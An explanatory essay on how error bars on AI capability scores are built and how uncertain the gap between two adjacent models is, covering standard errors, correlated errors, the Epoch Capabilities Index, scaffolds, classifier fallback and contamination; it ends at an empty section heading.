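# Error bars and shared uncertainty in capability differences between adjacent AI models

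## What the error bar on a capability score describes

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the news site ProPakistani reported. In data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI, which publishes the index, gave Claude Fable 5's score a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than six points.

A capability score is an estimate of how able a model is, usually based on its results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run a model on the benchmark and publish the result, sometimes with an error bar, which is a line through the point on the chart. The bar's length shows the uncertainty of the estimate, but publishers differ in which kinds of uncertainty they count and how much of it they draw, so two bars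 of equal length can mean different things.

### Standard errors and intervals

The simplest capability estimate is an average over questions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average is the share of right answers, p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger pool. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different average, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that chance difference. A single right-or-wrong mark has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

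SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, its score is 70% and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. Averages of many independent results closely follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 66% to 74%.

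Under this formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and many benchmarks are short. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has 164 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the standard error of a model that solves half of them at 4 points, which makes the 95% interval about 15 points wide. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it.

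Many charts show a bar of one standard error on each side of the score instead of a 95% interval. In the worked case, that bar runs from 68 to 72. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that such a range captures the true value only about 68% of the time, yet viewers tend to treat it as nearly certain. He found that AI developers who plot error bars at all mostly plot standard errors, often without a label. The only report he came across with 95% intervals was *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some publishers use 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors each way. The same 70% score could therefore have a bar of ±2.0, ±3.4 or ±4.0 points, and a reader who doesn't know which convention applies can misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of two.

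The percentage attached to an error bar can mean two things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value about 95% of the time if someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data, a statistical model and a prior, which is a distribution of what seemed plausible before the data came in. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Position* that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals.

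Confusing a confidence interval with a credible interval makes little difference on a large benchmark. With 350 right answers out of 500 and a prior that treats every true score as equally likely, the 95% credible interval is about 66% to 74%, the same as the confidence interval. The two can differ a lot on a small benchmark. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the credible interval under the same prior runs from 84% to just under 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the standard formula contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, a confidence interval for proportions that behaves better in small samples. The choice between confidence and credible intervals also matters more for an index, where the credible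 interval is only as good as the statistical model behind it.

### A fixed set of questions or the population behind it

If a model answers the same 500 questions twice, its score will probably change a little, because language models generate answers partly at random. What the score is meant to estimate determines whether the error bar should also account for the fact that the test could have used 500 other questions.

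An error bar on a capability score can describe uncertainty about a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, or on the wider population of questions they represent. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls this wider population an unseen "question universe". *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the two sets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Wang distinguishes two sources of error. Prediction noise is the randomness in a model's answers to a given question, and data noise is the randomness in which questions were included in the benchmark. Only prediction noise counts as error for the fixed set, while both count for the wider population.

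The difference is easy to compute. Let the 500 questions consist of 300 that the model always answers correctly, 100 that it always gets wrong, and 100 that it gets right half the time. Its expected score is 70%, as before. Only the last 100 questions contribute any prediction noise. Each of them has a variance of 0.25, so the average over all 500 is 0.05, and the standard error for the fixed set is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point. The remaining 0.16 of the original 0.21 comes from differences between questions, and it counts as error only when the target is the wider population. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers shrinks the first part and leaves the second alone:

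| Answers per question | SE for the fixed set | SE for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Without limit | 0 | 1.8 points |

With one answer per question, the textbook formula gives the standard error for the wider population of questions, which is the right-hand column. In this case, the 95% interval for the fixed set happens to run from 68 to 72, the same range as the one-standard-error bar for the wider population, so the two look identical on a chart.

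Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much the choice matters on real results. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the typical model, treating the 99 × 5 runs as 495 independent results gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repeat runs added little information about how they would do on other problems but showed that their scores on these 99 were quite stable.

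Researchers differ on which target to prefer. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) argues for the fixed set when reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, because a repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again and the spread in their difficulty is therefore not sampling noise. Wang would use the fixed set only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems, because on most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability. In his example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B is certainly ahead on those 100 questions, but its lead is weak evidence about other questions, because the random choice of questions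 alone gives each model's count a standard deviation of about 5.

Both positions are sound for the claims they address. But calling a model "more capable" is usually a claim about questions outside the benchmark, and for that claim the error bar will be too short unless it includes the uncertainty from sampling the questions. Arawjo quotes the label on a recent Anthropic chart, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this means resampling the answers to each problem while keeping the list of problems fixed, so the bars would describe only that fixed set.

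The longer bar assumes that the benchmark is roughly a random sample from a definable population. Zhou and colleagues took the newest public problems in order of date, and they concede that applying the bar to a wider population is therefore an idealisation. Neither bar accounts for a benchmark that tests the wrong skill or a model that was trained on the questions.

### Four kinds of scale

A raw score is the share of questions answered correctly, or an average of partial marks. It is easy to understand, but equal gains in score don't always represent equal improvements. Moving from 50% to 55% may take much less improvement than moving from 90% to 95%, or much more, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

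An IRT index puts models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The main example here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Near that score, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 5 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. An ECI value, like an IQ, is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which therefore have no interval.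 It reports a mean and a 90% credible interval for every other model.

A head-to-head rating comes from contests in which judges compare two models' work on the same task. The usual form is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Fable 5 by 130 points on GDPval-AA v2, a set of knowledge-work tasks. On the conventional chess scale, that lead means winning about 68% of contests. Fable 5.1's lead over another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, was within the confidence interval.

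METR measures capability with the 50% time horizon, the task duration at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Duration here means how long a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model may finish much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because horizons have grown exponentially, people usually compare them as ratios, such as one model's horizon being twice another's.

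### Adjacent models and the gap

Adjacent models are close in capability and usually in origin, such as a model and its successor from the same developer. The gap is the difference between their capability estimates on the same scale. For time horizons, it is convenient to use the difference between the logarithms, which is equivalent to comparing the horizons by their ratio.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in May and July 2026, are a typical pair of adjacent models. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Opus 4.8 at 157.7 (90% interval 155.6 to 159.8) and Opus 5 at 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7). The scores differ by 3.9 points, and the intervals overlap by 0.9. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one model's score, not in the difference between the two scores. Judging whether Opus 5 is more capable, and by how much, requires knowing how uncertain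 that difference is.

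## Why a gap can be known better than either score

If model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's, B may be the better model, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, easy questions would have raised both scores, and the ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that B is better. Wang uses this example to explain the value of testing models on the same questions. Error that moves both scores together cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and how much cancels depends on how closely the two errors are correlated.

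### The variance of a difference

Let A and B now stand for the two models' estimates, and let εA and εB be their errors, the amounts by which they miss the true values. Over many repetitions of the evaluation the errors average zero, and their typical sizes are the standard errors σA and σB. The estimated gap, A − B, misses the true gap by εA − εB. Squaring that gives

(εA − εB)² = εA² + εB² − 2εAεB

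and averaging over the repetitions gives

Var(A − B) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The gap's standard error is the square root of this variance. The first two terms are the variances of the two estimates. They add up even though the scores are subtracted, because an error in B affects the difference as much as an error in A. The last term comes from the average product of the two errors, called the covariance. Dividing the covariance by σAσB gives the error correlation ρ. If the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, the covariance is positive and the last term reduces the variance.

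This formula is a special case of the general rule for combining uncertainties in measurement science, which *Additive or multiplicative corrections* sets out. In that rule, each pair of inputs contributes its covariance multiplied by how much the result changes with each input. The difference A − B changes by 1 per unit of A and by −1 per unit of B, so the covariance term has a minus sign. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) gives the same formula for two models that answer the same requests.

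When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to √(σA² + σB²). Miller recommends this version when two developers have reported their scores separately, possibly on different random subsets of the questions. When both scores have the same standard error σ, the gap's standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The table lists this value for several correlations and applies the full formula to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If Epoch AI's 90% intervals are assumed to come from normal distributions, the standard errors are about 1.76 points for Opus 5 and 1.26 for Opus 4.8.

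| ρ | Gap's SE when both scores have SE σ | Gap's SE, Opus 5 minus Opus 4.8 | 90% interval for that 3.9-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.61σ | 2.4 | −0.2 to 7.9 |
| 0 | 1.41σ | 2.2 | 0.3 to 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 1.6 | 1.3 to 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.77σ | 1.3 | 1.8 to 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 0.8 | 2.5 to 5.2 |

When both scores have the same standard error, a correlation of ρ between their errors reduces the variance of the gap by a fraction ρ, compared with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would. (Miller's worked example with ρ = 0.5 gives a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this is an arithmetic error, since his formula gives 1/12.) The standard error falls more slowly, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.75. A negative correlation makes the gap less certain than independent errors would. It can arise if a mix of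 questions that raises one model's score lowers the other's.

The figures for the Opus pair rest on assumed values of ρ, because two separate intervals contain no information about it. Even if the errors are independent, the interval for the gap lies above zero, although the two models' own intervals overlap.

When a score on a single benchmark is an average over questions that both models answered, ρ is the correlation between the two models' marks across those questions. Anthropic found values between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a gap is usually about the same as that of one score, which implies a ρ of about 0.5 if the two scores have equal standard errors. He suggests that models resemble each other because they learn from similar data by similar methods. On multiple-choice tests,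 the results of models that score near chance look closer to independent. These figures don't necessarily apply to an index such as Epoch AI's, whose intervals also reflect other sources of error.

Each pair of models has its own correlation ρ. In one of Wang's examples, models B and B′ give similar answers while model A gives very different ones. The gap between B and B′ has a much smaller error than the gap between A and B, and a single error bar for each model cannot show both errors.

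### Two thresholds for the correlation

A "better known" gap can mean one that is more certain than the independence formula implies, or one that is more certain than a model's own score. The first, weaker claim holds whenever ρ is above zero. For models that answer the same questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) links this to a positive correlation between their conditional means. A model's conditional mean is the average mark it would get on a question over many attempts, so the condition is that the two models tend to score lower on the same questions.

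The stronger statement needs more. The gap is more certain than A's own score if

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB < σA²

The gap has a smaller standard error than score A when ρ > σB/(2σA). If both scores have the same standard error σ, the threshold is 0.5. Wang's typical pair has a correlation of about 0.5, so its gap is about as uncertain as either score. Across Anthropic's range of correlations, the gap's standard error falls from 1.18σ to 0.77σ as the correlation rises. On a single benchmark with one answer per question, a gap therefore cannot be assumed to be known better than the scores behind it, although it is nearly always known better than the independence formula implies.

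For the Opus pair, the gap is more certain than Opus 5's score if the correlation ρ exceeds 0.36. It is more certain than Opus 4.8's score, which has the smaller standard error, only if ρ exceeds 0.70. When one standard error is more than twice the other, the gap can't be more certain than the more precise score, because ρ would have to exceed 1.

The uncertainty discussed so far is measured in points. Relative to its size, a gap between adjacent models is usually very uncertain. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is smaller than that of Opus 5's score, but the lead could still be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.4 points, a fivefold range.

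### Shift, stretch and model-specific error

The correlation summarises how much error two estimates share but leaves open what kind of error it is. A simple model of the estimate X separates three kinds:

X = θ(1 + m) + s + e

Here θ is the model's true position on the scale. The common shift s adds the same number of points to every model, the common stretch m lengthens or shortens all distances on the scale by the same proportion, and e is the model-specific error. Subtracting one model's estimate from the other's gives

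A − B = (θA − θB)(1 + m) + eA − eB

The shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, however large it is. The stretch leaves an error of m(θA − θB), which is proportional to the gap. A 10% stretch turns a gap of 40 points into 44, but a gap of 4 into only 4.4. The stretch therefore adds little error to the gap between adjacent models, and it cannot change which model is ahead if m is above −1. The model-specific errors do not shrink with the gap, and if they are independent, their variances add in full. For a true gap of 4 points, a stretch with a standard error of 10% and model-specific errors of 1 point each, the gap's standard error is √(0.4² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.5 points, nearly all of it from the model-specific errors.

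In practice, two models' scores can move together. ProPakistani's June figures on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Epoch AI's data of 1 September put them at 162.5 and 161.7. Each score had risen by about a point and a half, while the lead had gone from 1 point to 0.8. The June figures are rounded, so the two increases may be less similar than they look. Epoch AI fits all scores jointly and warns that a model's score may change slightly as other results come in, even without new data on that model.

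The same index also shows how a stretch arises. Its statistical model produces thousands of draws, each a plausible set of positions for all models at once. According to Epoch AI's description of its method, it rescales every draw so that the two anchor models score 130 and 150. Suppose one draw places GPT-5, the upper anchor, at 151 instead of 150 and gets every other model right. Rescaling squeezes the 21 points between the anchors into 20 and compresses the rest of the scale in proportion. A model that belongs at 162 then lands at 160.5, and one that belongs at 158 lands at 156.7. The two scores are wrong by 1.5 and 1.3 points, but the gap between them is wrong by only 0.2. Because each draw contains every model, the draws also capture how the models' errors move together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as a benefit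 of the approach.

When model B is an anchor, its score is fixed, so σB is zero and the gap's standard error is σA. Subtracting the anchor's score from model A's published interval then gives the interval for the gap. For example, GPT-5 is an anchor fixed at 150, and GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 with a 90% interval from 148.6 to 150.8. That interval puts GPT-5.1 between 1.4 points behind GPT-5 and 0.8 points ahead.

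A shared error can shift two models' scores equally on one scale but not on another. Suppose an unlucky draw of questions makes the ARC-AGI benchmark harder by the equivalent of 5 points on Epoch AI's index. On Epoch's curve for the benchmark, models at 145 and 150 on the index would drop from about 48% and 72% to about 25% and 48%, so the gap would hardly change. Models at 155 and 160 would drop from about 88% and 96% to 72% and 88%, and their gap would grow from roughly 7 percentage points to 16. On the index scale, the harder draw shifts both models in each pair by the same 5 points. Their raw scores fall by similar amounts only in the middle of the range, because scores near the ceiling have little room to differ.

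### A new model measured worse than the old one

Comparisons between adjacent models often involve a newly released model, whose score is the less certain of the two. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that most of the benchmarks in its own version of the Epoch index were too easy for the model, and too few were at its level to estimate its score precisely. Anthropic calculated error bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported an index value of 162.0 with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0.

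Suppose the new model's standard error is 4 points and the old one's is 1.5. If the errors are independent, the gap's standard error is 4.3. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it is √(16 + 2.25 − 6), or 3.5. Even with perfectly correlated errors, it is 2.5. Perfectly correlated errors keep a fixed ratio, so whenever the old model's score is 1.5 points too high, the new one's is 4 points too high and the gap is 2.5 points too large. The gap's standard error can never be smaller than the difference between the two standard errors.

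The gap is still known more precisely than the new model's score, because that requires a correlation of only 0.19 between the errors in the two scores, but it can't be known as precisely as the old model's score.

The correlation may not be able to reach 0.5. If the only error the models share is a common shift, that shift can't be larger than the old model's total error, so ρ is at most σB/σA. Here that limit is 0.375, which makes the gap's standard error at least 3.7. A standard error of 3.5 requires a shared error that moves the new model's score more than the old one's, such as a stretch of the scale around an anchor closer to the old model.

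When the new model's own error dominates, measuring that model better is more useful than looking for more correlation. If extra benchmarks at its level cut its standard error from 4 to 2 and ρ stayed at 0.5, the gap's standard error would fall to 1.8, well below what it would be with the original data and perfect correlation.

The formula also assumes that each score's error is equally large in both directions, which fits some models poorly. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 3.8 points below its estimate and 7.0 above. On the public index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so most of its uncertainty is on the upper side. For such a model, a single standard error either overstates how far the gap could shrink or understates how far it could grow.

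### Correlated scores are not correlated errors

Two other kinds of similarity are easy to mistake for error correlation. The first is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which show how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as maths or coding), and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that a wide spread of release dates inflates such figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order.

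Those correlations compare benchmarks across many models of differing ability. Error correlation describes how two particular models' estimates would vary together if someone repeated the evaluation. If every model were given its own random sets of maths and coding questions, strong models would still lead in both subjects, so the two benchmarks would still be strongly correlated. But no two models would share an easy or hard set of questions, so their errors would be independent and the independence formula would be right. Anyone who used 0.73 as ρ for such a pair would understate the gap's standard error by almost half.

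Similar true ability can also be mistaken for correlated errors. Wang's two models, which got 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right, have almost equal scores. But if the questions one model gets right are unrelated to those the other gets right, ρ is zero and the standard error of their two-point gap is about 7 points. Conversely, a strong and a weak model can have positively correlated errors, because an easy set of questions raises both scores.

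Models of similar ability often make correlated errors. Wang plotted the results of many models question by question on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Models with similar overall scores tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. This pattern in current models might not hold for a pair built in very different ways.

Even two runs of the same model don't reach ρ = 1 if the model answers each question once per run. In the earlier 500-question example, differences between questions account for 0.16 of the 0.21 variance in a single mark. The two runs share that part, but the randomness in their answers is independent. The error correlation is therefore 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, even though the true gap is zero.

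## Sorting the errors two models share from those they do not

In the 500-question example, a score could miss the true value only because of the draw of questions and the randomness in the answers. A real evaluation has many other sources of error, including the evaluator's choices about which software runs the model, how much reasoning to allow, how to mark answers and how to handle refusals. A single ρ has to account for all of these, so anyone estimating a gap should first list the sources of error and decide which ones the two models share.

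### One test for every source

Sorting errors starts with specifying the claim, because the claim determines what counts as an error. Refusals, for example, are part of performance if the claim is about the product customers use, but they are an error if it is about the underlying model's ability.

Each source of error can be sorted by considering how the two models' estimates would move if the evaluation were repeated with only that source changed, such as the grader or the set of questions. If both estimates would move by the same amount, the error cancels in the gap between them. If only one would move, the whole error stays in the gap. If both would move by different amounts, the difference stays. This test applies the split into shift, stretch and model-specific error to one source at a time.

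| Source of error | Does it move both estimates equally? | What stays in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of questions | Largely, if both models answered the same ones | The effect of questions that suit one model better |
| Faulty answer key | Largely | A slight shrinkage, or more if the key rejects one model's way of writing answers |
| Common grader | Largely | Any leniency towards one of the models |
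| Misjudged benchmark difficulty | Largely, if both models took the benchmark | The whole error, if only one took it |
| Run-to-run randomness | No | All of it, though averaging repeated runs reduces it |
| Scaffold (software that gives the model tools and instructions) and prompt | In part, if both models use the same ones | An advantage for the model that the set-up suits |
| Effort setting (how much the model may reason) | Rarely | An advantage for the model with the more generous setting |
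| Refusals, or fallback to another model | No | Usually an understatement of the restricted model's ability |
| Contamination (test questions in the training data) | Only if both models saw them equally | Usually an overstatement of the newer model's lead |
| Developers' choice of which scores to publish | No | An advantage for the model with the more selective developer |
| Strengths confined to some benchmarks | No | An advantage that depends on the mix of benchmarks |

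The sorted list also determines ρ. If the sources are independent, their variances and covariances add, and ρ is the total covariance divided by σAσB. A model-specific source increases σA or σB but adds nothing to the covariance, so it lowers ρ.

For example, suppose the questions and answers give each model's score a standard error of 2.0 points, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 2.0, and the gap's standard error is √(8 − 4), or 2.0 points. If the models ran in different scaffolds, which added an independent error of 3 points to each score, each standard error would rise to √(4 + 9), or 3.6 points. The correlation would fall to 2/13, or 0.15, and the gap's standard error would rise to √(26 − 4), or 4.7 points. The models' scores on individual questions might still have a correlation of 0.5, because they contain no information about how either model would have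 done in another scaffold.

### Faulty keys, graders and missing questions

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are unanswerable, so every model fails them. True scores of 90 and 94 then appear as 85.5 and 89.3. Each score is off by about 4.5 points, but the gap only shrinks from 4 points to 3.8. The error does not cancel completely because it multiplies both scores by 0.95, which removes more points from the higher score.

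A 5% rate of faulty tasks is realistic. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5–10% of that benchmark's tasks are invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports a similar rate, up to 5%, from a study of nine popular benchmarks.

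The calculation assumes that the fault affects both models. In one benchmark that the Stanford researchers examined, the answer key accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". If a fault like that affected 5% of the questions, and only the newer model wrote its answers in the rejected form, the older model would still score 90, but the newer one would drop from 94 to 89.3, turning its 4-point lead into a 0.7-point deficit. Faults do affect models unevenly in practice. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after a revision. The questions that only one model fails are therefore the ones to inspect first.

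Using the same grader for two models raises a similar problem when the grader is a language model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because they shared some of its wrong answers, and lowered the scores of more accurate models, because some of their right answers differed from the key. If the grader's accuracy lies between that of a model and its successor, the measured gap is therefore too small. The inflation was often larger for models from the grader's own developer, so a grader can favour its developer's model over a rival's.

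A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent graders.

Two models may also have taken slightly different versions of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems. Leaving them out would raise the score by 3.2 points in the extreme case of a model that solves every other task and none of those 16. For GPT-5 Mini the change was 0.1 points, so this source of error matters little here. On an index that combines benchmarks, misjudged benchmark difficulty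 is a bigger concern if the new model has not yet taken some of the benchmarks that determined the old model's position.

### Scaffolds, prompts and the service that runs the model

On tasks that require a model to act, such as repairing software, the scaffold can matter more than the difference between two adjacent models. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain's examples are older:

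| Model | Score with one scaffold | Score with another | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% | 24.6 points |

The higher DeepSeek figure comes from the developer, so the two DeepSeek results may differ in more than the scaffold. In the first two rows, giving both models their better scaffold narrows the gap between them only from 39.3 points to 37.0, because most of the scaffold error cancels. Giving only one model its better scaffold changes the gap by 8 or 10 points, depending on which model gets it.

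Using one scaffold for both models removes much, but not all, of the error. Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's set-up. Two models from the same developer are more likely to suit the same tools than models from rival developers are. The alternative is to run each model in the best product available for it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products for assessing what frontier models can do.

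The effect is not always large. METR (2026) ran models in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex and found neither obviously better than its own default scaffolds for measuring time horizons. Prompts also seem to matter little on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, differences of that size can't be distinguished from chance.

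The provider that serves a model can also cause errors. Epoch AI sent the same questions to open models through several providers and ran into cut-off answers, rate limits and lost settings. One provider never received the effort setting for gpt-oss 120B, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. These faults make a new model's first scores too low, which understates its lead over its predecessor.

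### When an older model answers for the new one

Claude Fable 5 is a difficult case because Anthropic's safety classifiers screen each prompt before it reaches the model. If a classifier flags a prompt, for example because it concerns biology or cybersecurity, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how evaluators dealt with this. Artificial Analysis (2026) let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged prompts, which affected about 8% of the tasks in its index, and reported a blended score of 64.9. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with the fallback answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% by the first method and 94th with 55.56% by the second.

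For example, the new model might score 70% without restrictions and the old one 65%, with classifiers flagging 8% of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. With fallback to the old model on flagged tasks, the new model's score is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 65, or 69.6%, and its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.6. With refusals counted as failures, its score is 64.4%, and it appears to be 0.6 points behind. Fallback reduces the gap by 8% of the gap itself, while counting refusals as failures reduces it by 8% of the new model's whole score, or 5.6 points.

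Fallback also makes the two models' results more alike, because the same model answers the flagged tasks for both. This higher correlation narrows the error bar on the gap, while fallback also makes the measured gap too small. The problem is worst where the classifiers flag almost everything. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, performs far better than Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 on these tasks therefore measures the product's performance but misses most of the difference in ability between the underlying models.

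When a model is compared with a rival, there is no reason to expect fallback to pull the gap towards zero. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.0 point on the tasks it completed alone and by 2.0 points when the evaluators included tasks that Opus 4.8 had helped with.

A comparison between two models should count fallback the same way for both. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a score of 80.52% for that model with fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% for its successor with fallback, and 79.03% when fallback-assisted tasks count as failures. The successor is 4.5 points ahead if both scores include fallback, but 1.5 points behind if only the older model's does. Even when both scores include fallback, the conditions differ, because Fable 5.1 could fall back on the newer Claude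 Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8.

### Contamination and the choice of scores

Contamination is shared if both models have seen the same test questions. Suppose the answers to 10% of the questions appeared in training data, and a model that saw them gets all of those questions right. True scores of 70 and 74 become 73 and 76.6 if both models saw the answers, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. If only the newer model saw them, the gap grows to 6.6. The second case is a particular risk when comparing a model with its successor, because the successor's training data usually extends to a later date. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used competition mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025, which appeared after the training data of the study's older models ended.

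SWE-bench Verified is more exposed to contamination than most benchmarks. Its tasks come from public software projects, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on the code, but some may have learned it better than others. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, citing increasing contamination as one reason in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without including its questions. This raises the score by more than it raises general ability, and a search for copied questions will not detect it.

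Selective publication can create a lead even if the individual scores are unbiased. If a developer runs ten benchmarks with independent errors of 2 points each and publishes the five results that most exceed expectations, the average published score will be about 1.5 points too high. If the predecessor's developer published all ten, the gap between the two models will be overstated by the full 1.5 points.

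Epoch AI found little sign that developers misreport the scores they publish. It compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs, and no difference was statistically significant. But the check was weak. Both sides used the same 198 questions, so the error from sampling questions should have cancelled, yet Epoch AI judged the differences against standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points that appear to include it. An overstatement therefore had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Six of the seven scores from the developers themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven exceeded its results by 1.1 points on average. The check also can't detect benchmarks that a developer ran but didn't report.

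Real strengths can have the same effect as selective publication. Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's index but had the highest score on only five of the index's ten benchmarks. A different mix of benchmarks would have changed its lead, so the lead includes some model-specific error when used as a measure of general capability.

### How often two models fail on the same questions

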